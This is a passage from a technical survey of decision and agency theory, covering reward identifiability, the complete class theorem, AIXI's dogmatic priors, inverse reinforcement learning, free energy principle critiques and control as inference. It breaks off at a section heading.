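Some reward can explain any policy because the reward has more free terms than the policy. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, the reward consists of $nk$ numbers. The policy supplies only $n(k-1)$, since the probabilities in each state sum to one, and the remaining $n$ are the values $v(s)$. If the reward could depend only on the state, it would have just $n$ numbers to fit the policy's $n(k-1)$, and one of those $n$ would be an additive constant with no effect on behaviour. Almost every policy would then have no reward for which it is optimal.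 So the claim that an agent maximises reward may be empty or may be open to refutation, depending on what the theorist lets the reward depend on.

### What Wald's theorem excludes

The best-known result of this kind about priors is the complete class theorem, which the statistician Abraham Wald proved in the 1940s. It concerns decision rules, which assign an action to each possible observation. A rule's risk is its expected loss, which depends on the true state of the world. One rule dominates another if its risk is no higher in any state and lower in at least one. A rule is admissible if no other rule dominates it. A Bayes rule minimises the average risk under some prior.

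In the hallway, let the robot read the sign for free and lose 1 if it picks the wrong door. The sign is right three times out of four, which gives these risks:

| Rule | Charger on the left | Charger on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Always go left | 0 | 1 |
| Always go right | 1 | 0 |
| Follow the sign | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Go against the sign | 3/4 | 3/4 |

The simplest form of the theorem assumes that the world has finitely many possible states, and that the set of achievable risks is bounded below and includes its lower boundary. Every admissible rule is then a Bayes rule for some prior, and every rule that is not a Bayes rule is dominated by one that is. The proof is geometric. Since the robot can randomise between rules, the achievable pairs of risks fill the quadrilateral whose corners are the four rows of the table. Admissible rules lie on its lower left edge. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026)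 explains that through any such point one can draw a line (with more states, a hyperplane) that has the whole set on one side, and that the line's slope gives the relative weights the prior puts on the states. In the robot's case, following the sign is optimal for every prior that puts between 25% and 75% on the left door.

So the theorem excludes going against the sign. It also excludes ignoring the sign and tossing a coin, which has a risk of 1/2 in both states. No prior can justify either. But always going left is admissible, even if every charger is on the right, because it is optimal for anyone at least 75% sure that the charger is on the left. The theorem does not imply that a prior is reasonable or that the agent has one. A spring-loaded arm that opens whichever door the arrow points to is also a Bayes rule. This matters when researchers invoke the theorem in experiments on cultured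 neurons.

Even these exclusions hold only because the loss was fixed in advance. Going against the sign is the right rule for a robot whose loss is lower in the empty room. A theorist who can choose both the prior and the loss can explain every rule in the table.

Wald's theorem needs stronger conditions when there are infinitely many states. According to *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (2016), Wald essentially required the loss and the risk to be equicontinuous, meaning that they vary smoothly in a uniform way. *Towards Machine Wald* (2015) credits the statistician Lucien Le Cam with relaxing Wald's conditions, so that the loss need not be bounded and the set of decisions need not be compact. Compactness roughly prevents a sequence of states or rules from running off to infinity, and without it an admissible rule may be only a limit of Bayes rules. For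 example, the sample mean is an admissible estimate of a single unknown mean when the noise is normally distributed, but it is optimal only for a "prior" spread evenly over the whole number line, which cannot sum to one.

A method can be such a limit and still be inadmissible. *Aggregation of Pareto optimal models* (2021) gives Charles Stein's counterexample. When someone estimates three or more means at once and adds up the squared errors, shrinking the sample means towards a fixed point is more accurate on average than using the sample means themselves, whatever the true means are. Another estimator dominates the shrinkage estimator in turn. Dominance can therefore rule out a method that looks sensible, provided that the loss and the possible worlds are given.

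### A prior for every policy

The list of possible worlds matters as much as the loss. If we add two more hallways, one for each position of the charger, in which the sign is wrong three times out of four, then following the sign has risks of 1/4, 1/4, 3/4 and 3/4 across the four worlds. Going against it has risks of 3/4, 3/4, 1/4 and 1/4, and a coin toss has a risk of 1/2 in each. The risks of every rule add up to 2, so no rule can do better than another in one world without doing worse in some other world, and so dominance excludes none of them.

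*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves the same result for the class of all computable environments, where every policy is Pareto optimal (another word for admissible). If another policy does better than $\pi$ in some environment, the two must choose different actions after some history. Some computable environment reproduces this history, then gives the maximum reward forever if the agent takes the action $\pi$ would take next, and zero reward forever otherwise. The other policy does worse than $\pi$ in that environment, so it does not dominate $\pi$. The environment only needs to store one history and one action, so it is a finite POMDP, and the result also holds for much smaller classes of environments.

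AIXI is a theoretical agent that Hutter proposed in 2000 as a model of ideal intelligence. It gives every computable environment some prior probability, with more for those that have shorter programs, and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, but so is an agent that does nothing. AIXI also has the highest possible score on a measure of intelligence by Shane Legg and Hutter, which averages an agent's reward over all computable environments. But that average uses the same kind of prior, and the length of a program depends on the programming language (formally, the universal Turing machine). In pure prediction, the choice of language hardly matters, because changing it adds at most a constant number of errors. Leike and Hutter show that it can determine how an agent that acts will behave.

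Their main construction is the "dogmatic prior". Start with an ordinary prior $\xi$ over environments and any computable policy $\pi$. Define a new environment $\nu$ that behaves just as $\xi$ predicts while the agent follows $\pi$, and pays nothing forever after the first departure. Then mix the two:

$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi.$$

As long as the agent follows $\pi$, both parts predict the same observations, so its probability for $\nu$ stays at $1/(1+\varepsilon)$. If rewards are scaled so that total value lies between 0 and 1, departing from $\pi$ has an expected value of at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the agent is 99% sure that departing leads to zero reward forever, and it follows $\pi$ as long as it expects a value above 0.01 from doing so. In a task with a reward for each correctly predicted bit, such a prior can make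 AIXI follow a policy that gets only a third of the bits right, when tossing a coin would get half.

It follows that for any Legg–Hutter measure, some version of AIXI scores close to the minimum, and that any computable policy scores close to the maximum on some such measure. For an agent with a finite lifetime, there is a prior under which all policies are equally good. Under this prior, a random key scrambles the agent's actions before they reach the environment, so no action makes any difference on average.

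One test for excluding these priors as unnatural is to require a short translation program between the chosen language and a standard one. Leike and Hutter point out that this only moves the choice to the standard language. Their bounds also suggest that simple dogmas would tend to pass the test. Translation in one direction takes about as many bits as a description of $\pi$ and $\varepsilon$, plus a fixed overhead, and a policy such as "never move" has a very short description. Translation in the other direction takes $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ bits, or 7 for $\varepsilon = 0.01$.

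Narrower assumptions give better guarantees. In MDPs where no mistake is permanent and the agent looks ever further ahead, the value of the Bayes-optimal policy converges to the best possible value. The threat of ruin also doesn't affect an agent in a prediction task if it cares only about the next step. For the full class of environments, an agent called BayesExp adds deliberate exploration to Bayesian planning, and its average performance approaches the optimum whatever the language. To explore enough, it must try actions that it considers very likely to be disastrous. It might also meet the standard by falling into a trap, because even the best policy available from then on earns little.

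### Reading a reward off behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer an agent's reward from its behaviour. One of its central results comes from the opposite problem of designing a reward. Engineers often add bonuses to speed up learning, but these can backfire. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives a small example in which a cyclist loses 1 point for every move and receives 100 at the goal. If the designer adds 3 points for each move towards the goal, a move forward and a move back together earn $2 - 1 = 1$, so riding back and forth forever earns more than reaching the goal. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm saw similar behaviour in a more complicated simulation, where their bicycle circled the starting point at a distance of 20 to 50 metres.

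Potential shaping avoids the problem because the agent loses the bonus when it turns back. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, prove that potential shaping never changes which policies are optimal, and that any other added reward can do so unless one assumes more about the MDP. This invariance helps the designer, but it also prevents an observer from ever detecting the potential in an agent's optimal behaviour. The free values $v(s)$ in the formula of Cao and colleagues are such a potential with the sign reversed.

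How much an observer can learn depends on the type of data. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* works out what remains ambiguous in a known environment even with unlimited data:

| Data | Rewards that the data cannot separate |
|---|---|
| A policy that takes all the optimal actions, and only those | Any that make the same actions optimal |
| A policy that makes mistakes, with costlier ones exponentially rarer | Those that differ by potential shaping, or by shifting reward among possible next states without changing its expectation |
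| Comparisons by a judge who errs more often when two stretches of behaviour are close in value | Those that differ only on impossible transitions |
| Comparisons by a judge who never errs | Also those that differ by a positive multiplier, and in some environments by other increasing transformations that keep zero at zero |

In the last two rows, a judge who makes errors reveals more about the reward than a perfect judge, which may seem surprising. A perfect judge always picks the better of two stretches of behaviour, so its choices reveal only which one is better. If a judge instead picks the better one 73% of the time in one pair and 99% in another, those rates also reveal how much better it is in each pair. But this works only if the judge's errors have exactly the assumed form, and a wrong assumption about them would lead to inferring the wrong reward.

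Shifting reward among possible next states can do harm once the environment changes. Suppose an action leads to either of two places with equal probability. A reward of 1 in both places has the same expectation as a reward of 101 in the first and −99 in the second, so the two reward schemes produce the same behaviour. If the probability of reaching the first place rises to 60%, the expected reward is still 1 under the first scheme but becomes 21 under the second. If it falls to 40%, the second scheme's expected reward is −19. The same work proves that this freedom allows any expected reward for state–action pairs whose transition probabilities have changed. Again, restricting the form of the reward, here by not letting it depend on where the action leads, removes the problem.

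These results all assume that the observer knows how the agent turns rewards into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann drop this assumption and describe a person by a reward and a "planner", a function from rewards to policies that includes all of the person's biases and errors. For any policy and any reward, some planner maps that reward to that policy, since a planner may ignore its input and always produce the same policy. The robot that walks into the empty room might like empty rooms and plan competently. It might also want the charger but choose the worst actions for reaching it, or want nothing and move by habit.

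Armstrong and Mindermann argue that Occam's razor, which usually resolves this kind of result by favouring the simplest explanation, does not work here. Let the true explanation be a planner $p$ and a reward $R$, and measure complexity by the length of the shortest program. A program can run $p$ on $R$ to get the policy, then assign reward 1 to whatever that policy does. This gives the reward $R_\pi$ again. Pairing it with a planner that takes the highest-reward action at each step adds only a few lines to the true explanation. So does pairing the opposite reward $-R$ with a planner that minimises whatever $p$ would maximise. These false explanations therefore cannot be much more complex than the true one, and Armstrong and Mindermann expect some to be simpler, because the true one must include many facts about human irrationality. This last claim is a conjecture, based on evidence such as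 the variety of people's judgements about which choices are rational and the failure so far to find a simple theory.

They conclude that observers need "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, and that people must already share such assumptions, since they often agree about one another's motives. This seems right, but the result applies only to observers who know nothing about the planner, and a psychologist who has measured someone's memory or eyesight knows something about it.

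### How an explanation regains content

Observing behaviour in several environments can separate explanations that fit equally well in one. For example, if an agent with $\lambda = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$ takes the left path 73% of the time and the right path otherwise, the left path is worth 1 more to it. The extra reward may come from the path itself, or from a final prize worth 1.11, which discounting reduces to 1. A second agent with the same reward but $\gamma = 0.45$ can show which explanation is right. If the reward comes from the path itself, the second agent also goes left 73% of the time. If it comes from the prize, the left path's advantage shrinks to 0.5 and the second agent goes left only 62% of the time.

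Cao and colleagues generalise this. If two agents differ sufficiently in their discount rates or in the effects of their actions, either their policies determine a shared reward up to a constant or no single reward fits both. The theory has content because the second case is possible. With $n$ states and three actions per state, two policies contain $4n$ independent numbers, while a shared reward has only $3n$. No shared reward can therefore explain most pairs of policies. In practice, inferring the reward from two environments that barely differ magnifies any error in the estimated policies. The theorem also assumes a particular way of planning for both agents. An agent that tries to maximise $R$ and one that tries to minimise $-R$ behave identically in every environment, so observing them in more environments cannot distinguish them.

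A prior can also be measured independently. The robot that always goes left is optimal if it is at least 75% sure of the left door. Suppose its records of the thousand buildings it has visited show the charger on the left in half of them. An observer who takes the robot's prior from those records and knows that it wants the charger must predict that it will follow the sign. If it keeps going left, the Bayesian account of its behaviour is wrong, or at least needs another assumption, which the observer can check in turn. Ernst and Banks used the same strategy in their experiment on sight and touch.

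Preferring simpler explanations helps narrow the choice, despite Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. Simplicity favours a short reward with a known planner over a long table of what the agent did in each state. But it cannot separate a good explanation from its close copies, such as a program that works out the good explanation's predictions and then rewards the agent for fulfilling them. Testing predictions in new tasks exposes some of these copies. If the charger moves to a third room, the reward for reaching the charger predicts that the robot will go there, but a reward for the robot's old actions predicts nothing until someone has watched what it does. Cao and colleagues want the agent's actual reward for this reason. A reward that merely reproduces behaviour is enough to imitate an agent in its current environment, but not to forecast its response to a change.

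### Can the free energy principle be false?

Critics have called the free energy principle empty more often than any other idea in this area. In its general form, it says that any system that persists and has a boundary with its surroundings behaves as if it were inferring their state. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes calls it a tautology. He argues that if the principle is true by definition of everything that maintains its bodily integrity, it cannot imply anything specific about how an organism does so. Friston's followers often write that an organism learns a model of its environment in order to minimise free energy. Byrnes replies by imagining an organism that evolved in perfectly uniform surroundings. It would have nothing to learn and no machinery for learning, yet the principle would still apply to it. He doesn't dispute that many organisms learn, but he denies that the principle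 is a reason to believe they do.

Byrnes also complains that, in practice, every claim he had seen about the brain's algorithms was easier to discuss without the principle. When a cold lizard moves to a warm spot, one can describe it as a reinforcement learner with a reward for warmth, or as an animal that "predicts" a constant body temperature and acts to make the prediction come true. Byrnes finds that the second description only adds confusion.

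*A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* accepts much of the first charge but denies that it is damaging. It argues that the principle is valuable because it supplies a common vocabulary for agents of any design, including AI systems whose architecture nobody can yet foresee. It also argues that neither description of the lizard is the normal one, and that ordinary scientific work should establish which algorithm better predicts the lizard's behaviour. That is a fair answer, but such work would test the algorithm rather than the principle. The principle concerns beliefs about the present, while an agent with goals needs beliefs about the future, and the reply makes an important concession when it calls Friston and his co-authors' step from one to the other unconvincing. It treats active inference as a theory that the principle inspired but does not entail. If so, a successful experiment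 on active inference gives the principle little support.

Friston defends the principle as a method of modelling. In a 2023 paper on "Bayesian mechanics", which the reply quotes at length, Maxwell Ramstead, Friston and colleagues separate principles from mechanical theories. A principle is a piece of mathematics that helps scientists derive equations of motion for a class of systems. Those equations become testable once scientists link their terms to measurable quantities. They argue that the principle itself is true in the way a theorem is true, so it is a mistake to ask for an experiment that could refute it. They compare it to the principle of stationary (or least) action in physics, according to which a system follows a path that makes a quantity called the action stationary. Physicists compute the action from a function called the Lagrangian, and they choose a different one for each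 kind of system.

Beren Millidge, who has both worked on active inference and criticised it, takes the comparison with least action seriously. Given almost any law of motion, a physicist could presumably find a Lagrangian to match, so least action is also hard to falsify. But so is a "principle of prime action" that Millidge invents, on which the action of every path is a prime number, because with enough ingenuity one could find functions that satisfy it. Least action is better because the Lagrangians it needs are short and simple, and because it led physicists to results they would have struggled to find otherwise, such as Emmy Noether's theorem connecting symmetries with conserved quantities. (It also rules out some laws of motion. In 1941 the mathematician Jesse Douglas found pairs of equations of motion that no Lagrangian produces.) The free energy principle should likewise be judged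 by the simplicity of the models it leads to and by new discoveries, and Millidge thinks it is too early to say whether it has produced many outside its own literature.

He adds that the principle can also fail by not applying to anything interesting. Its standard form assumes a particular kind of random noise, a stable long-run distribution over the system's states, and a statistical boundary, called a Markov blanket, such that the inside and outside are independent given the state of the boundary. Whether a brain meets these conditions is an empirical matter, but no living thing meets them exactly, since organisms age and die. Physicists treat planets as points and lose almost no accuracy, but nobody has shown that the free energy principle stays as accurate when its assumptions are slightly violated. Whether it does is a more useful question than whether the principle is falsifiable, because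 one can imagine how to answer it.

*A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (Biehl, Pollock and Kanai, 2021) objects to the mathematics that the modelling defence takes for granted. It identifies two definitions of a Markov blanket in the literature. The first restricts which parts of a system directly influence which others, and the second requires the inside and outside to be statistically independent given the boundary. Counterexamples in the paper prove that neither definition implies the other. Some later papers add a condition that removes certain interactions between the parts. Together with the first definition, this condition prevents the sensory states from directly influencing the inside of the system, which makes it doubtful that they are sensory at all.

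Their main target is the "free energy lemma", the step that is supposed to turn physics into inference. Write $\psi$ for the external states, $b$ for the boundary and $\mu$ for the internal states, and let $p$ be the system's long-run distribution. The lemma asserts that there is a distribution $q(\psi \mid \mu)$, the "belief" that the internal states encode, such that the internal states and the active part of the boundary move as if to reduce

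$$F(b,\mu) = -\log p(b,\mu) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(\psi \mid \mu)\,\|\,p(\psi \mid b,\mu)\big).$$

The original argument already describes this motion using the first term alone, so the lemma holds only if the second term has no effect on the motion. Biehl and colleagues show that no $q$ meets this condition in some systems, including some linear systems with Gaussian noise, which are about the simplest that the theory covers. When the second term does not affect the motion, it may still be greater than zero, in which case the "belief" is not the correct posterior.

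Letting $q$ depend on the boundary as well as on the internal states makes the lemma true, but only trivially. One can then set $q$ equal to $p(\psi \mid b,\mu)$, and the second term vanishes for every system. The belief is then correct by definition, and $F$ is only another name for $-\log p(b,\mu)$. The lemma is still false if the internal states alone must encode the belief. The theorist is choosing the belief to fit the system, just as $R_\pi$ was chosen to fit any policy.

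Biehl and colleagues do not claim to have refuted the general idea, and leave open whether someone could repair the formal steps. *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* points to a 2022 version that follows a system's path through time and does not need a stable long-run distribution, and warns against judging the principle by older work. None of these objections applies to an agent a researcher has built to minimise free energy. The researcher writes the agent's beliefs and preferences into its program before it acts, and can compare its behaviour with that of any other agent.

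## Control as inference: choosing actions by conditioning on success

Control as inference takes a reward function as given and treats the search for a good policy as a problem of inferring probabilities. Suppose that a robot acted at random, and that an observer knows only that it did well. The observer can infer a probability distribution over the actions the robot took, and the robot can adopt that distribution as its policy.

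*Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) traces the idea to Rudolf Kalman, who described in 1960 how an algorithm for estimating the state of a linear system could also control it. In 2003 Hagai Attias proposed planning with the algorithms that statisticians use to infer hidden states from noisy data. Emanuel Todorov then described a class of MDPs that are especially easy to solve with such algorithms, because choosing an action amounts to choosing the next state. Bert Kappen reached the same solution starting from continuous time, Marc Toussaint adapted approximate inference algorithms to planning, and Brian Ziebart used the model to infer rewards from behaviour. The tutorial presents this work as one construction, and later authors, including the critics, mostly start from its formulas.

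### The optimality variable

An MDP already specifies the probability of each next state. Control as inference adds a binary variable $O_t$ for each time step, the optimality variable, which equals 1 if the step was a success. Its probability depends on the reward:

$$P(O_t = 1 \mid s_t, a_t) = e^{r(s_t,a_t)}.$$

Levine grants that this may look "peculiar and arbitrary" at first. Its advantage is that the exponential turns a sum of rewards into a product of probabilities, one for each step, and inference algorithms work on products. If all actions are equally likely beforehand, the probability of a whole trajectory $\tau$, given success at every step, is

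$$P(\tau \mid O_{1:T}=1) \propto \Big[P(s_1)\prod_t P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\Big]\exp\Big(\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)\Big).$$

The bracketed term is the probability that the environment produces these states in response to the actions. The last factor gives more weight to trajectories with a high total reward.

No probability can exceed 1, so the definition makes sense only if rewards are never positive. Subtracting the largest possible reward from every reward ensures this, and it leaves the posterior unchanged as long as all trajectories have the same number of steps.

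To extract a policy, an algorithm works backwards from the last step and computes the probability that everything from the present onwards succeeds. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the logarithm of this probability after action $a$ in state $s$, and let $V(s)$ be the corresponding quantity before the agent has chosen an action. Up to constants,

$$V(s) = \log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}, \qquad \pi(a\mid s) = e^{Q(s,a)-V(s)}, \qquad Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \log \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[e^{V(s')}\big].$$

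These equations resemble the Bellman equation. The first replaces the maximum over actions with a "soft" maximum, which approaches the ordinary one when the differences between Q-values are large. The third departs from the Bellman equation more seriously, because it averages the exponential of the next state's value instead of the value itself.

### Optimism about chance

Suppose option A gives a reward of 1 for certain, while option B gives a reward of 3 with probability 0.25 and otherwise nothing. B's expected reward is 0.75, so a reward maximiser chooses A. To condition on success, suppose a reward of $r$ leads to success with probability $e^{r-3}$. A then succeeds with probability $e^{-2} \approx 0.135$. B succeeds with probability 1 when its reward is 3 and $e^{-3}$ when its reward is 0, which averages to about 0.287. If the agent is equally likely to choose either option before conditioning,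 the posterior probability of B given success is $0.287/(0.287+0.135) \approx 68\%$.

The calculation is correct, but a success is evidence of good luck as well as of a good choice. Among the successful robots that chose B, 87% received the payment, whereas a robot that chooses B tomorrow has a 25% chance of receiving it. Levine warns that such a policy may take extreme risks for a small chance of a high reward. Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2026) call the problem "optimistic inference" in *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*

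Rescaling the rewards does not help. If we multiply every reward by 3, the posterior probability of B is 99%. As the multiplier grows further, the agent ends up comparing options by their best possible outcome, however unlikely. If we multiply every reward by 0.1, the posterior favours A, but with a probability of only 50.4%. In this problem, an agent that conditions exactly therefore cannot be both decisive and nearly indifferent to risk.

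The attitude to risk comes from the exponential. In a single choice, exact conditioning ranks options by their average probability of success, so whatever function turns reward into that probability acts as a utility function. An exponential curves upwards, so a person with such a utility function likes gambles. *Not all uncertainty is alike* (2026) shows that, for rewards with Gaussian noise and no discounting, conditioning on an exponential success variable adds half the variance of the reward to its mean. The paper rejects the exponential for its own model of exploration and uses a logistic curve, which flattens out at high rewards. For the rewards of 0, 1 and 3, a logistic curve gives A a probability of 54%, even with exact conditioning.

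The problem disappears if outcomes are deterministic, because conditioning on success cannot make a lucky outcome more likely when only one outcome is possible. If B pays exactly 0.75 every time, the average of $e^r$ is $e^{0.75}$, and the posterior favours A with a probability of 56%. In a longer deterministic problem, each action leads to a single next state, so $\log \mathbb{E}[e^{V(s')}]$ equals $V(s')$ and the third equation above has the same form as the ordinary Bellman equation.

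### Holding the dynamics fixed

Variational inference shows what the optimistic agent is doing wrong. Let $q$ be any distribution over trajectories, made up of a policy $\pi$ and a forecast $q(s' \mid s,a)$ of what each action leads to. With success as the data, the variational free energy with its sign reversed is a lower bound on the log probability of success:

$$\log P(O_{1:T}=1) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_q \sum_t \Big[\, r(s_t,a_t) + H\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\big) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(\cdot\mid s_t,a_t)\,\|\,P(\cdot\mid s_t,a_t)\big)\Big] + \text{constant}.$$

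If $q$ is unrestricted, the maximum is reached at the exact posterior. The last term inside the sum is then a penalty for assuming that the environment is more favourable than it is. In the example, raising the probability that B gives a reward from 25% to 87% adds a penalty of 0.86 nats but increases the expected reward from 0.75 to 2.61. The gain exceeds the penalty, so the optimiser makes the change. Levine describes this as an agent that has some control over the dynamics and is penalised for using it.

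Levine's repair is to take that control away by requiring $q(s'\mid s,a) = P(s'\mid s,a)$. The KL term vanishes, and what remains is the expected reward plus the entropy of the policy. The third equation becomes

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[V(s')\big],$$

and the other two stay the same. Each option now has a weight equal to the exponential of its mean reward, $e^1 \approx 2.72$ for A and $e^{0.75} \approx 2.12$ for B, so the agent takes A 56% of the time.

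This constraint comes from a causal fact, that choosing B does not affect whether B pays, and does not follow from probability theory. One normally restricts $q$ because computing power is limited. Here the exact posterior is easy to compute and the restriction leaves the bound 0.56 nats too low, but the worse approximation gives the better policy. Levine calls the step "a bit unsatisfying" before showing that it is a form of structured variational inference, in which one fixes part of $q$ in advance. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls the optimism an artefact of exact inference. That seems right only if one adds that the exact answer is correct for an observer looking back on a success.

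The choice of restriction also matters. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) shows that, for an agent unsure of the dynamics, the inferred dynamics can again be biased towards high-value states if the only restriction is to treat the dynamics and the visited states as independent. Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020), in *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference*, make the same assumption as Levine for the same reason. They compare control as inference with active inference, which encodes goals in a prior instead of a likelihood.

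### What the entropy term does

Even with the dynamics fixed, the agent maximises the sum of expected reward and entropy rather than reward alone. Researchers call this objective maximum entropy reinforcement learning. The agent takes the worse option 44% of the time because this mixture scores 0.89 in expected reward and 0.69 in entropy, or 1.58 in total, while always taking A scores only 1. Weighting the entropy by a temperature $\alpha$ is the same as dividing every reward by $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the agent takes A 92% of the time.

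The term also affects which states the agent seeks. At $\alpha = 1$, a room with one charger worth 1 has a soft value of 1, while a room with two such chargers has a soft value of $1 + \log 2 \approx 1.69$, although the robot can use only one of them. The robot would therefore give up as much as 0.69 in reward to reach the room with two chargers. Levine distinguishes this from the common practice of adding an entropy bonus only at the states an agent visits, which does not encourage it to seek out states that offer such choices.

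Assuming that all actions are equally likely beforehand is also a choice, and Levine points out that any other prior over actions can be moved into the reward. For example, a prior of two in three on A has the same effect as an extra reward of $\log 2$ for choosing A. We therefore cannot tell from behaviour alone whether an agent chose A out of habit (the prior) or preference (the reward). Engineers use this freedom when they fine-tune a language model with its original version as the prior.

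Deriving such a policy does not require an optimality variable or the fiction of "observing success". *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (Gottwald and Braun, 2020) derives the same exponential form from the principle of maximum entropy, which is to choose the most spread-out distribution with a given average. The temperature is then whatever value produces that average.

If the reward can be chosen freely, the equivalence rules out very little behaviour, because the formula of Cao and colleagues gives a suitable reward for any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability. The equivalence has been more useful for designing algorithms. Soft Q-learning replaces the maximum in Q-learning's update with a soft maximum, and soft actor-critic trains one network to estimate values and another to choose actions. Both optimise expected reward plus entropy, using a reward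 that the engineer has fixed in advance.

### What kind of inference is planning?

"Inference" can mean several different calculations on the same model. *What type of inference is planning?* (Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues, 2024) shows that the usual ones differ only in which entropy terms they include in a variational objective, and that planning requires a combination none of them uses.

| Type of inference | What it finds |
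|---|---|
| Maximum a posteriori (MAP) | The single trajectory with the highest weight |
| Marginal MAP | The best sequence of actions fixed in advance, averaging over outcomes |
| Marginal | A distribution over all trajectories |
| Planning | The best policy, which can respond to each outcome |

MAP and marginal MAP fix a robot's actions in advance, so the robot cannot react to events. In the hallway with an unreliable sign, it gains nothing from reading the sign, because its next move cannot depend on the arrow. Marginal inference allows reactions but spreads probability over actions.

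Planning inference keeps the entropy of the next state given the state and action but drops the entropy of the action given the state, a change called the planning correction. *Active Inference is a Subtype of Variational Inference* (2025) expresses this correction in terms of free energy, where its sign changes and it becomes a penalty on uncertainty about the agent's own actions.

The correction does not remove the optimism by itself. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues include a parameter for risk, and only in a limit of that parameter does their planner maximise expected reward. In an appendix they combine it with the temperature. Writing $c$ for the price of changing the dynamics (the inverse of their parameter), the objective is

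$$\mathbb{E}_q[\text{reward}] + \alpha \times \text{entropy of actions} - c \times D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{forecast}\,\|\,\text{true dynamics}).$$

The choice between A and B then comes out in four ways:

| | Changing the dynamics costs $c = 1$ | Changing the dynamics is forbidden ($c \to \infty$) |
|---|---|---|
| With action entropy ($\alpha = 1$) | B, 68% of the time | A, 56% of the time |
| Without action entropy ($\alpha = 0$) | B, always | A, always |

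Exact conditioning is in the top left cell and Levine's repair is in the top right. The planning correction moves the agent from the top row to the bottom one, so on its own it makes the agent choose B every time. Nuijten and colleagues write that the correction addresses optimistic inference and turns the objective into maximising expected reward. This holds only if the agent's forecasts also match the true dynamics. Under the objective, exact conditioning could not be both decisive and indifferent to risk because multiplying the rewards by a number amounts to changing $\alpha$ and $c$ together. In the same objective, Levine's constraint is the limit of an ever larger penalty, although the modeller still has to choose to take the limit.

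In that limit and without action entropy, the problem becomes a linear programme already used to solve MDPs. The new result concerns problems too large for that programme. Thirty on–off variables, for instance, have more than a billion joint states. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues adapt belief propagation, an approximate inference method that passes messages between related variables, to plan instead of computing a marginal distribution.

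They tested the method on 5,000 random problems small enough to solve exactly. When the dynamics were very random, it beat every other type of inference at estimating the best achievable utility and at choosing the next action, including the types they computed exactly. When the dynamics were nearly deterministic, exact MAP and marginal MAP did better, as the theory suggests, because their answers then coincide with the optimal plan. The results were similar on six domains from a 2011 planning competition. The new method was competitive in the four that were almost deterministic, and in the other two it clearly outperformed a marginal MAP planner from the family that came second in the 2018 competition.

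In another test, an agent could give up some reward to make its environment less dependent on quick reactions. The marginal MAP planner did so and earned 0.33, while the new planner did not need to and earned 1. The type of inference therefore affects behaviour, and one can predict the direction of the effect from the randomness of the environment.

### Not knowing the environment

So far the agent has known the odds, but a reinforcement learner usually has to discover them. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) argues that the popular formulation ignores this uncertainty. It replaces each unknown reward with its average under the agent's current beliefs, so a reward known to be 0 and one equally likely to be +2 or −2 receive the same weight.

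In O'Donoghue and colleagues' example, an agent has $N$ actions. Action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 either always gives 2 or always gives −2, with equal odds, and one trial shows which. Each of the remaining actions gives 0.999. They measure an agent by its regret, the reward it loses compared with always taking the best action. With enough episodes ahead, the optimal strategy is to try action 2 immediately. The regret is 0 if the action is good and 3 if it is bad, an average of 1.5.

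Thompson sampling, a much simpler strategy, has an average regret of 2. In each episode it draws one possible world from the agent's beliefs and takes the best action for that world, so here it tries action 2 half the time until it learns which world it is in. With $N = 100$ and rewards in their original units, soft Q-learning gives action 2 a weight of 1 and the other actions a total weight of about 269. The "posterior" probability of action 2 is therefore 0.4%, although the agent's beliefs give it a 50% chance of being the best action. Soft Q-learning waits about 270 episodes on average before trying action 2, compared with 100 for choosing uniformly at random.

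O'Donoghue and colleagues favour repairing this with K-learning, which O'Donoghue had introduced in 2018. K-learning averages the exponential of the Q-value over everything the agent considers possible, instead of exponentiating the average Q-value. The same operation made option B look too attractive, but here it is useful. If we multiply the rewards by 10, K-learning takes action 2 with 99% probability, while soft Q-learning takes it about once in two million episodes.

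After one trial the agent knows the reward for action 2 and the extra weight disappears, whereas option B remains a gamble however often the agent takes it. Optimism is therefore a reasonable way to explore unknown rewards, but a mistake when the outcome depends on chance. In larger problems, K-learning adds a bonus of $\beta\sigma^2/2n$ to the expected reward, where $\beta$ is the multiplier on the rewards, $\sigma$ is a constant that sets the scale of the uncertainty, and $n$ is the number of times the agent has tried the action in that state. The bonus resembles the half-variance that exact conditioning adds for Gaussian noise, except that it shrinks as $n$ grows.

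K-learning's average regret in the example is at most 2.2. O'Donoghue and colleagues also tested the algorithms on DeepSea, a grid in which the agent reaches the only positive reward by moving right at every step, with a small penalty for each move right. Soft Q-learning's learning time grew exponentially with grid size, while K-learning and Thompson sampling scaled well. They found the same pattern when they replaced the tables with small neural networks.

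This critique does not affect control in a known environment, where there is nothing to explore. O'Donoghue and colleagues also accept that soft algorithms are easy to implement and often work very well when exploration is not the bottleneck. The critique does weaken one of the attractions Levine lists for the framework, that it provides a natural exploration strategy. The randomness of a soft policy makes an agent try different actions, but it does not favour those the agent knows least about.

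### The probability that an action is optimal

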